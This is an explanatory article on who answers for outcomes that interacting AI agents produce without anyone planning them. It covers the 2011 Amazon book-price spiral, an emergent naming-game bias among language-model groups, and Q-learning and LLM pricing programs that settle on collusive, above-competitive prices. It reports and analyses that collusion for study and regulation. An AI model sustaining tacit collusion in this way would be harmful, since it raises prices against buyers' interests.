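# Accountability for collective outcomes that no one planned among interacting AI agents

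## Unplanned outcomes and what it means to answer for them

In computing, an agent is a program that acts for a person or a firm without asking for approval at each step. It may set a price, place an order on an exchange or choose a word in a conversation. Many agents now often react to other agents. For example, shops' pricing programs read each other's prices, and trading programs respond to each other's orders. Together they can produce a result that nobody planned, such as prices well above the competitive level or a market crash. The problem of accountability is who, if anyone, should answer for such a result, and by what standard.

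*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, calls a system's behaviour "emergent" when it arises from the interaction of the system's components and nobody could deduce it from the components singly. A slightly narrower definition is more useful for accountability. An emergent outcome is a result of the interaction of several agents that no agent or designer aimed at, and that an examiner would not find in any one agent alone. The definition excludes intended outcomes because a person who writes a program to fix prices is responsible in the ordinary way. Darius and colleagues add that good behaviour by the parts does not guarantee a good effect from the whole, so the effect needs to be assessed at the level of the whole. Most legal rules instead focus on what one person or firm did.

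### Two booksellers and a book about flies

A simple case from April 2011 involved no machine learning. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work that had gone out of print. Eisen recounted in *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)* (2011) that Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy was listed at $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

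Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out what the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were doing. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes his finding that once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If bordeebook starts a round at price B, profnath moves to 0.9983 × B, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B, or 1.2684 × B. Both prices therefore rise by nearly 27 per cent a round. Ten rounds multiply them by about 10.78, which takes $2,198,177.95 to roughly $23,698,700. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), citing CNN, reports that Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, and the peak on 18 April was $23,698,655.93, so the two rules account for the whole climb to within fifty dollars.

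Neither rule does anything odd by itself. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would list the book at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06, and neither would change its price again. When the programs respond to each other, the product of their two multipliers decides the outcome. Prices climb without limit if it is above 1 and sink towards zero if it is below 1. Neither seller chose this number, and it appeared in neither program.

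Each rule also had a plausible purpose. A seller with a copy in stock wants to be slightly cheaper than its competitors. wow-wuzz's *Algorithms and expensive books* (2011) reports Eisen's guess that bordeebook had no copy and intended to buy profnath's if an order came in, so that its price had to cover that purchase. Both programs lacked what Eisen called a "built-in sanity check".

Accounts differ on who stopped the price spiral. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed and lowered the price. The news agency UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon employee had probably corrected the prices by hand, and gave the new prices as $106.23 and $134.97. Multiplying $106.23 by bordeebook's 1.270589 gives $134.97 to the cent, so it looks as though somebody changed only profnath's price and bordeebook's rule kept running. If the spiral started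 near these prices and went through one round a day, it had been running for about six weeks before Eisen's laboratory saw it.

### Unbiased agents, biased groups

Two lines of arithmetic were enough to explain the booksellers' spiral. Other emergent outcomes are much harder to infer from the behaviour of individual agents, as an experiment with language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words come next, shows. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a naming game played by groups of 24 agents. At each step the experimenters drew two agents at random, and each agent picked a name from a list, which in the simplest version contained the letters Q and M. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record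 of its own last five encounters. The instructions did not mention a group, and the agents earned no points for agreement across it. The experimenters shuffled the order of the letters each time so that position on the list could not favour one.

They first tested agents with an empty memory. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it in 5,016. For all four models in the study, the split was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The groups then played 40 times for each model, and every group settled on one letter. That letter was M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude.

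The Claude result alone would prove little, because a fair coin gives a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. In the standard mathematical model of the game, even a slight individual bias ends in agreement on the favoured name, so groups could magnify a bias too small for the test of single agents to catch. But this does not seem to explain the Llama 3 result, because those groups ended on M every time even though agents with an empty memory picked M slightly less often than Q, 2,435 times in 5,000.

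The bias arises through memory. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter; after a mismatch, it almost always switched to its partner's. The letters were interchangeable up to this point. But an agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that started with Q and failed twice in the same way went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This difference raised the overall chance of M to 56 per cent by the third encounter. Later agents then met M more often, matched on it more often, and repeated it.

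So "no bias in the single agent" means no bias in a single agent with no history. Testing one agent with every possible history would reveal the asymmetry. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did roughly this, recording a model's choice probabilities for every memory state and using them to simulate groups. The simulation is necessary because the histories that arise depend on how the group plays. Using pairs of socially loaded words instead of letters, they found that some groups strengthened the individual preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference where single agents had none. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", groups converged on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with two others, although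 the single agents hardly differed. The favoured word won more often in larger groups, and beyond some size it won every time. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the models in the experiment may simply be repeating what their training data contain about such games. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and recognised that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that play would converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had assumed a single partner, and that two partners who lock in on their first match would hinder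 agreement across a group. Their stronger point is that knowing coordination games converge does not explain why an agent would converge on M. The objection therefore somewhat weakens the finding that groups agree, but does little to weaken the finding that bears on accountability, that they lean one way.

Any single group has to settle on something, though, so one group settling on M is no evidence of bias. A bias toward M shows only over many runs. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether a given consensus reflects collective reasoning, systematic bias or chance, a question an investigator would face after the fact.

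### High prices without an agreement

In both cases so far, the agents were not trying to gain an advantage over anyone. Pricing is different, because sellers gain when prices stay high. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. This can be rational for each seller individually, and a worked example shows why.

The numbers come from Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, who used them for an experiment with language models as the sellers. Four sellers each offer one product that costs 1.00 to make, and all set prices at the same moment, round after round. Seller i's share of the buyers is

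q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p_1)/0.25) + … + exp((2 − p_4)/0.25) + 1]

where p_i is its price and the final 1 stands for buyers who walk away. A seller's profit per round is (p_i − 1) × q_i. Two prices serve as landmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, given the others' prices; here it is 1.33. The monopoly price is the one that would maximise the sellers' joint profit; here it is 2.05.

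Suppose all four charge 2.05 and one considers a cut. If the other three stay at 2.05, trying prices in the formula shows that the best option is a cut to about 1.61.

| Situation | Price | Share of buyers | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at the competitive price | 1.33 | 0.246 | 0.0815 |
| All four at the monopoly price | 2.05 | 0.191 | 0.2011 |
| One seller undercuts: that seller | 1.61 | 0.587 | 0.355 |
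| One seller undercuts: each of the others | 2.05 | 0.097 | 0.103 |

For one round the cut is very attractive: it earns 0.355 instead of 0.2011, a gain of about 0.154. But suppose the rivals respond by going back to the competitive price for good. From the next round on, the seller earns 0.0815 instead of 0.2011, a loss of about 0.120 every round. Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor δ, the weight that a seller puts on profit one round ahead relative to profit now. A loss of 0.120 in every later round is worth 0.120 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Setting that equal to the gain and solving gives

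δ = (0.355 − 0.2011) / (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56

Undercutting is unprofitable when the discount factor is above 0.56. A program that reprices daily is well above that threshold. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, its daily discount factor is about 0.9997. The same calculation for two sellers gives a threshold of about 0.39, so more rivals make high prices harder to sustain, but not by much when prices change daily.

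The result assumes that rivals punish a price cut forever. If they punished for a single round and then returned to 2.05, the cut would always be profitable, since one round of punishment costs at most 0.120. Two rounds are enough to deter a cut once δ exceeds about 0.74. The competitive price is also stable at every discount factor, so the calculation shows that high prices can last, even if the sellers never communicate, but not how four sellers would arrive at them.

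To measure how far a market has gone in this direction, Lee and others use a collusion index, Δ. It is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index Δ is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. In this market, an average profit of 0.14 gives (0.14 − 0.0815)/0.1196, or about 0.49. Because the index measures profits rather than prices, it can be low even when prices are high. If all four sellers charged 3.00, most buyers would leave, each seller would earn about 0.034, and Δ would be about −0.40, even though the remaining buyers were paying more than twice the competitive price. The fly book priced at $23.7 million is an extreme example, since it earned its sellers nothing at that price. For this reason Lee also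 reports an index based on prices.

### Kinds of failure and kinds of accountability

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. In the report's example, a language model tuned to American driving rules and one tuned to Indian rules failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. Conflict is failure among agents whose objectives partly differ, where some other outcome would have left at least one better off and none worse off, as when fishing fleets empty a shared lake. Collusion, including tacit collusion, is cooperation where people want competition. The booksellers fit less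 neatly. Their prices suited neither of them, which is conflict in this wide sense, but the cause was a feedback loop between crude rules, which the report treats as a risk factor and not as a type of failure. The naming game fits none of the three, since the agents wanted to match and did. The report lists liability for multi-agent harms and the "diffusion" of accountability among its open problems.

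Accountability is difficult to assign partly because "accountable" has several meanings, which may apply to different people. It can mean having to explain what happened. In the bookseller case, an outsider did that using only the public prices. It can also mean being open to blame, which normally requires some control over the outcome and some knowledge of what was coming. Each bookseller could have put a price ceiling in its program and checked its own listing, so a little blame for carelessness seems fair, though hardly blame for the spiral itself. When no person meets the usual conditions for blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

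Accountability can also mean having to pay compensation. Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm whether or not they were at fault, and some theories of responsibility similarly separate compensation from blame. Finally, accountability can mean having to fix the problem and keep it from recurring. Someone who did nothing to cause the problem may be best placed to do this. Amazon wrote neither pricing rule, but as the market operator, which sets and enforces the rules under which agents meet, it could see both listings and take down either.

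The answers can change over time. Before the naming-game results, a developer who had tested a model on its own and found no bias could reasonably say that nobody knew groups would behave differently. A developer who deploys groups of agents today without testing them as groups has a weaker excuse.

### Rules for agents and standards for outcomes

A regulator can try to prevent or correct these outcomes with conduct rules or outcome standards. A conduct rule limits what a single agent or firm may do, for example by capping its prices, and an inspector checks compliance by examining that agent or firm. An outcome standard tests the joint result, such as how far prices lie above the competitive level. With conduct rules, people know in advance what is required, and a breach can be attributed to a particular agent or firm, but the rules can miss harm that arises from permitted conduct. Outcome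 standards address the harm directly, but they need a benchmark and don't establish who is responsible when the result falls short. Lee can compute Δ exactly because Lee wrote the demand formula. An authority examining a real market has to estimate costs and demand, and if it finds Δ close to 1 among four sellers, it still has to decide what each of them owes.

Three questions apply to any case, whether an experiment, a court ruling or a crash. How did the outcome arise? Who answered for it, or could have, and under what rule? Would rules governing each agent separately have prevented it?

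The examples differ most on the third question. For the booksellers the answer is yes, and one compliant seller would have been enough. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $200, profnath's price could never have passed $199.66. For the naming game, every model in the study would have passed the obvious test, which checks a single agent with no history for bias. A test that covered all histories and then simulated a group might have caught the problem, but that is no longer really a test of one agent. For tacit collusion, even writing the rule is hard. Each seller holds its price while its rivals hold theirs and cuts when they cut. Sellers in competitive markets do both every day, and US antitrust law, which treats joint pricing as a conspiracy only if there is an agreement, forbids neither.

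## Self-taught pricing programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used simulations to test whether programs that know nothing about a market and cannot communicate would arrive at high prices by themselves. The arithmetic of undercutting does not settle that question, and the modern debate about pricing programs starts from the study's result. The computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had reported in 2008 that learning programs cut output and so raised prices, but the 2020 study also tried to find out why prices stayed high.

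### The market and the learning rule

The main experiment has two sellers, in a market that Lee later enlarged to four. The demand formula is the same, except that the denominator has two prices instead of four, and a unit again costs 1. The 2 in the formula is each product's quality. The 0.25 measures how different buyers consider the products, so a smaller number would mean that buyers switch over smaller price differences. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.223 a round, and the monopoly price is about 1.93, at which each earns 0.337.

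Each program picks from 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It bases its choice on both programs' prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It has no access to the demand formula, and it treats its rival's price like any other feature of its environment.

The programs use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error the long-run value of each action in each situation. A program keeps a table with one row per situation and one column per price, 3,375 cells in all. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. After each round it rewrites one cell:

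new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, and s′ is the situation the round led to. The maximum is the highest entry in the row for s′, which is the program's estimate of the best return from there on. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, scales that future value down. The learning rate α determines how far a single round moves the estimate. In the setting Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, α is 0.15, so the old estimate keeps 85 per cent of its weight.

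Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last round, and one program now cuts its price to 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78. The program earns about 0.354 this round instead of 0.323. Suppose also that its entry for this cut was 6.40, and that the best entry in the new situation is only 6.00 because low prices have tended to follow. The new entry for the cut is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 6.35, so the cut's estimated value falls even though it raised profit this round. By comparison, charging 1.78 forever alongside the rival is worth 0.323/0.05, or 6.46.

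A program that always chose the price with the highest entry in its table would never learn whether prices with lower entries earn more. So in round t each program ignores its table with probability e^(−βt) and picks a price at random. In the main setting, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so about two-thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds and under 2 per cent after a million. Random choices alone update each cell about 20 times. The starting entries equal the average payoff against a rival that prices at random.

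A run ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Runs took about 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how much the programs explored. A computer can finish these in seconds, but two shops that repriced every five minutes would need about eight years for 850,000 rounds.

### How high the prices went

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. The collusion index Δ, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers capture, was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. In the main setting it was 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 a round for each seller. The two programs settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions; in the rest they kept different prices, cycled between prices, or both.

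Calvano and colleagues report that the index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Part of that fall probably occurred because the programs learned less thoroughly. Four sellers need tables of more than 750,000 cells, but the amount of exploration had stayed the same. When the economists increased exploration with three sellers, the index rose to about 0.75. Random entry and exit by one seller lowered high prices the most, but the index still stayed well above zero.

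Two control experiments showed that high prices appeared mainly where the threat of retaliation could deter undercutting. In theory, a seller that ignores the future has no reason not to undercut a rival, and a seller with no memory cannot respond to a rival's cut. When the economists lowered δ to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16. That is close to competitive, since rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the grid gives 0.12. Programs without memory also earned only slightly more than the rounding would explain.

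### Forcing one program to cut its price

To test whether a threat was involved, the economists let both programs settle, then forced one to charge the price that would earn it the most in a single round. The rival followed its own table throughout, and the first program went back to following its own from the next round on.

The rival cut its price at once, to about 1.54 in sessions that had settled at 1.78, whatever the size of the forced cut. The program that had made the forced cut also kept its price low, on average just above its rival's. Both then raised their prices in steps, and in most sessions prices had recovered after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. The permanent punishment in the textbook calculation never appeared, which makes sense because any random experiment during training would have triggered it and trapped both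 programs at low prices.

Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, based partly on the losses. When they forced a very small price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next round. They argued that punishment would look like this, whereas a system merely drifting back to its resting point after a push would not first move further away. Deeper responses were also correlated with higher profits across the grid, at 0.76. In about half the sessions of the main setting, they found that neither program could have done better against the other on the path that play actually took.

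Whether the programs colluded depends on the definition of "collusion", a term that economists who study cartels generally reserve for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. If each program keeps its price high only because it hasn't learned that cutting it would raise profits, buyers are no better off, but the sellers are making a mistake rather than colluding. Much of the later literature is about which of these the programs were doing.

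### Programs that never find the profitable cut

A mistake of this kind is easy to produce. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) gave their programs starting entries far above any profit the market could yield. Whatever price such a program tries earns less than its entry, so the entry falls and the program moves on to another price. It stops searching once its entries have fallen to match the profits it has earned. These programs settled on prices well above cost even when they had no memory or gave no weight to future profit, and so could not have been responding to a threat. Asker and co-authors also tested a fix in which the program works out, after every round, what the prices it did not charge would have earned, and updates all its entries together. Among programs that counted only current profit, this brought prices down to the competitive level.

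Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* by comparing the programs directly. In a market with identical goods, a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2, memoryless programs with the inflated starting entries again settled on prices well above cost. Programs with neutral entries and random exploration almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With one round of memory, the randomly exploring programs charged high prices only when they gave future profits a high weight. In their reply, the researchers accept that "spurious" collusion exists but attribute it mainly to the starting entries. They add that a program can compute the profit from prices it did not charge only if someone gives it information about demand.

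Banchio and Mantegazza found another way the same kind of error can arise, in which the learners' mistakes become linked. They studied memoryless programs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Each program updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. While both defect, both get poor results, and their estimates for defection fall quickly until cooperation looks better. They switch at about the same time, so each one's experience of cooperating comes largely from rounds in which the other cooperated too. An occasional experiment makes defection look attractive again, and the cycle repeats. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. According to the 2023 reply, it requires limited exploration, and the programs learn to defect if they make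 more random trials or start with neutral estimates.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argued that imperfect exploration could explain apparent collusion without any sophisticated strategy. In their simulation, programs that operate batteries quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and a regulator that stepped in during the learning phase could restore good outcomes. If poor exploration fully explained the original experiment's results, more exploration should have lowered profits there. But over most of the grid, the programs that explored more captured a larger share of the monopoly profit, and only very high levels of exploration reversed this.

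In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) questioned the simulation's realism more than its mechanism, and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The later version, in *Management Science*, argues that the programs take too long to learn to collude for any firm to care. Both firms must also commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same prices to choose from, and start it at the same moment, even though the first alternative the economists tried earned more. Firms that managed all this would probably have needed an explicit agreement.

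Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their programs learned slowly, but they offered evidence that this might become less of a problem. Profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and firms can train programs in simulation before using them. When the economists paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Their 2023 reply cites work by Frick in which a different class of program learned to collude much faster. The objection about identical settings is harder to answer with these experiments, because the main ones all used identical programs.

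Until recently the dispute rested almost entirely on simulation. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) give a proof for any number of sellers and any finite list of prices. Their programs start with every table entry at zero and choose prices at random, favoring prices with higher entries. All sellers then have a positive probability of locking in a high price once experimentation ends, and the paper gives an explicit lower limit for that probability. The proof follows one possible history, in which every seller happens to charge the high price in every experimental round. The entry for that price grows, the others stay at zero, and no seller learns that undercutting is profitable. The same argument works for the competitive price, so which price the sellers lock in depends on luck in the early draws. The proof shows that high prices can arise this way but gives little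 information about how often, since the history it relies on becomes very unlikely when experimentation is long. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the finished tables do contain punishments, so the same learning rule can produce high prices with or without them.

### A second look at the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs in the original market, repeated the forced price cut, and found the same pattern. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, prices recovered in 4.7 rounds on average, and the cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs.

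Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. This gave the rival more customers, yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same thing. In a 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues noted that textbook punishment strategies also respond to price increases, but they agreed it was puzzling that programs learned to do this by trial and error.

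Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the return of prices after a cut to the structure of the finished tables. Once learning stops, each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation, so play must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs, every situation led to the same repeating sequence, so prices return to it after any change, whether a cut or an increase. Calvano and colleagues had also seen this in 92 per cent of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation after any disturbance. Some of these returns happen by chance. Prices returned in 70 per cent of trials with tables of random numbers, compared with 99 per cent with trained tables, and took about 14 rounds instead of 5.

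This also weakens the argument from small cuts. Neighbouring cells in a lookup table can hold very different prices, so even after a small cut the programs may well pass through lower prices instead of returning directly to their usual ones. Chance does not explain everything, however. A price drawn at random from the grid would average 1.70, while the rival's typical response is 1.51, close to the competitive price. The programs seem to have learned to price fairly competitively whenever they are away from their usual prices. That hurts a rival that cuts its price, even if the response does not depend at all on what the rival did.

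In a more damaging test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best possible plan against each rival's finished table. This plan could include further price cuts, whereas the forced cut lasts one round before the program goes back to its old table. On average, the plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the program's actual behaviour, and both programs were already doing as well as they could in only one pair. The threat, if it is one, deters a single clumsy cut but leaves a more profitable plan available. The tables were large enough to hold a proper threat, since the researchers built punishing strategies by hand in tables of the same size.

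These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, which put the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2 per cent and concluded that a clever opponent could gain little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier figure measures the gain from changing one move and then reverting to the learned table. That reading fits Calvano and colleagues' description of solving a system of linear equations, because finding the best complete plan is not a linear problem. Differences in training explain some of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, but present evidence supports "punishment" more as a description of how the rival's price moves than as an explanation of why prices stay high.

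Prices depend more on which programs are paired than either reading would suggest. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched trained programs with rivals they had not trained against, and kept learning switched off, an index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A rival of a different type has a similar effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) set a Q-learning program against a language model. Prices were only 2 per cent above the competitive level when the Q-learner's table was frozen, and 8 per cent above when it kept learning.

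Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove that one seller can lower the market price by replacing its program with a simple strategy that does about as well over time as the best fixed price. In their model, the cheapest seller takes the whole market and prices run from 0 to 1. If a seller with no more than the median profit switches, the average market price with N sellers is at most about (ln N + 1)/N. This limit is 0.33 for ten sellers but 0.85 for two, so it guarantees little in a duopoly. The proof assumes that the other sellers started from strategies on which none could improve, which the trained pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso mostly had not reached. It also assumes that the other sellers do not adapt to the switch. If they can, prices may stay high.

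### What the programmers chose, and what they owe

Nobody instructed these programs to collude, but the programmer chose each program's goal (its own profit), how much weight it gave to future profit, its memory of the rival's last price, the starting entries, the amount of exploration and the list of permitted prices. Several of these choices strongly affect the result. In one variant of the 2020 experiment, very high starting entries and no random exploration produced almost perfect collusion. In practice, though, a programmer makes these choices for only one side of the market, because the rival chooses its own program.

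In 2010, only a programmer who read computer science journals closely could have foreseen the outcome. The risk has been public since 2020, when *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) warned that programs could adopt collusive pricing rules without human intervention, oversight or even knowledge, and called for a change of policy. A firm that now uses a learning program with a memory of its rivals' prices, and never checks where its own prices settle, can hardly claim to be surprised. It still could not have predicted the price in advance, because that depends on the other program and on chance in early experiments.

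Two rules for each program could have prevented the outcome in this simulated market, but only in combination. Banning memory of past prices would have worked in the 2020 experiment, but not with the inflated starting entries used by Asker and co-authors. Requiring programs to explore widely from neutral starting entries would have fixed those programs, but patient programs with memory would still have charged prices as high as before. In the 2023 comparison, programs subject to both rules priced competitively. However, the two rules together would prevent sellers from responding to a rival's price, and responding to a rival's lower price is a large part of competition.

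The two readings of the experiment imply different duties. If a program contains a rule for retaliating, an authority can look for that rule and forbid it. Calvano and colleagues point out that investigators could demand the program and test it in a copy of the market, which they could never do with a manager's mind. A firm that ran such a test, found retaliation and kept using the program would be at fault in a fairly ordinary sense, even without an agreement that US antitrust law could prohibit.

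If the high price is a joint error, there may be no such rule to find. An inspector who tested one frozen program against an unfamiliar rival would see nearly competitive prices and might clear it. The firm would then have a duty of care to explore enough while training, test against varied rivals and watch the resulting prices. The regulator would monitor the market itself and perhaps disturb the pairing, for instance by requiring retraining. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend exploring this approach, but the 2020 rematching suggests that programs that keep learning would soon return to high prices.

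Calvano and colleagues once saw "little reason to worry" about the second possibility. If high prices were only failed learning, they wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2019), better programs would presumably stop making the mistake. The firm's incentives make this plausible, since a seller who learns that its program is missing 10 or 17 per cent of its possible profit has good reason to replace it. But the replacement might learn a threat that works, and the seller would then have good reason to keep it.

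## Language models as rival sellers

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn a market, which was one of the main reasons to doubt that firms would use them to set prices. A language model is already trained on a vast amount of text, so a seller can describe the job in a paragraph and get a price within seconds. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

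Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would also reach high prices. They put two copies of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, into the two-seller market of the 2020 Q-learning experiment, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each run lasted 300 rounds, which would take 25 hours if the sellers repriced every five minutes, so the objection about slow learning does not apply here.

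### One job, two wordings

In every round, each model received its unit cost, the most any customer would pay, and a table of the last 100 rounds with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It also received two short text files, one of plans and one of insights, that it had written the round before. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the table and these files were its only memory of earlier rounds. In a test with a single seller, all 12 runs reached the monopoly price normally, but only 6 of 12 did when the researchers wiped both files between rounds. The instructions left out the demand formula and the fact that the rival was a program, and they contained nothing about cooperating or retaliating.

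Fish and colleagues always instructed the model to make the user's long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. In the "profit wording", they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting wording", they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times and measured the last 50 rounds.

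Both wordings produced prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69, about 15 per cent above that level, and the sellers captured about 55 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. With the profit wording, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and joint profits came close to the monopoly level.

The reminder about undercutting worked without giving the models new information. When the researchers asked whether pricing below the competitor would typically sell more, models with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20. Wording also affected profits in auctions. Bidders whose instructions mentioned that low bids save money kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6 per cent for those whose instructions mentioned that high bids win.

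It is also hard to guess which wording will lower prices. In theory, sellers that care less about the future should find high prices harder to sustain, so Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting wording that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685, and price wars came up 1.7 times as often in the models' plans.

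The result also appeared in February 2026, when the researchers repeated the profit wording with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. The average price was 1.79. Profits were a little over 40 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, lower than the near-monopoly profits of the GPT-4 runs.

### Price wars in the plans

The plans gave the researchers a written account in ordinary English, which a Q-learning table does not provide. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of these came from the profit wording, which had also produced the higher prices. A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its prices, so Fish and colleagues tested the link by rewriting the plans. They reset each run to a point in rounds 2 to 13, replaced one model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price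 wars, blanked its insights, and let it choose a price. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered it by 0.038.

Both treatments blanked out the insights, so the difference between them must come from the sentences. The effect is small, though, and was measured one round ahead and early in the run. At 0.039, it is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, which fits the researchers' description of price-war concerns as a contributing factor.

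The models might not actually have fought a price war. In the last 200 rounds, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller went with a cut by the other of only about 0.01 in the next round under the profit wording, and about 0.002 under the undercutting wording. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment would be very mild. Even if the first seller's cut were permanent and the response built up over time, the other seller's price would fall by only about 0.02. By the demand formula, a seller that moved from 1.80 to 1.70 would then earn 0.345 a round instead of 0.327. The measured responses are averages over mostly small price changes, and a large cut might provoke a harsher response. Still, when the researchers paired the two wordings, the model with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more. It looks as though the models kept prices up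 partly to avoid a war that neither was likely to start. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly found that the Q-learners, faced with each other's apparent threats, left a profitable plan unused.

### Sellers with different goals and data

Real competitors will rarely use the same model with the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues also set a language model against a Q-learner, and they tested several other differences between sellers. Most of their sellers used a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough for a firm to run on its own computers. They ran each condition ten times. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

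Two patient sellers, whose instructions set a discount factor of 0.95, ended at a price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. Two sellers with a discount factor of zero ended at the competitive price. An exact instruction to ignore the future worked where the vaguer preference for early profit had not, although in a different model. A patient seller paired with an impatient one ended 10 per cent above the competitive price.

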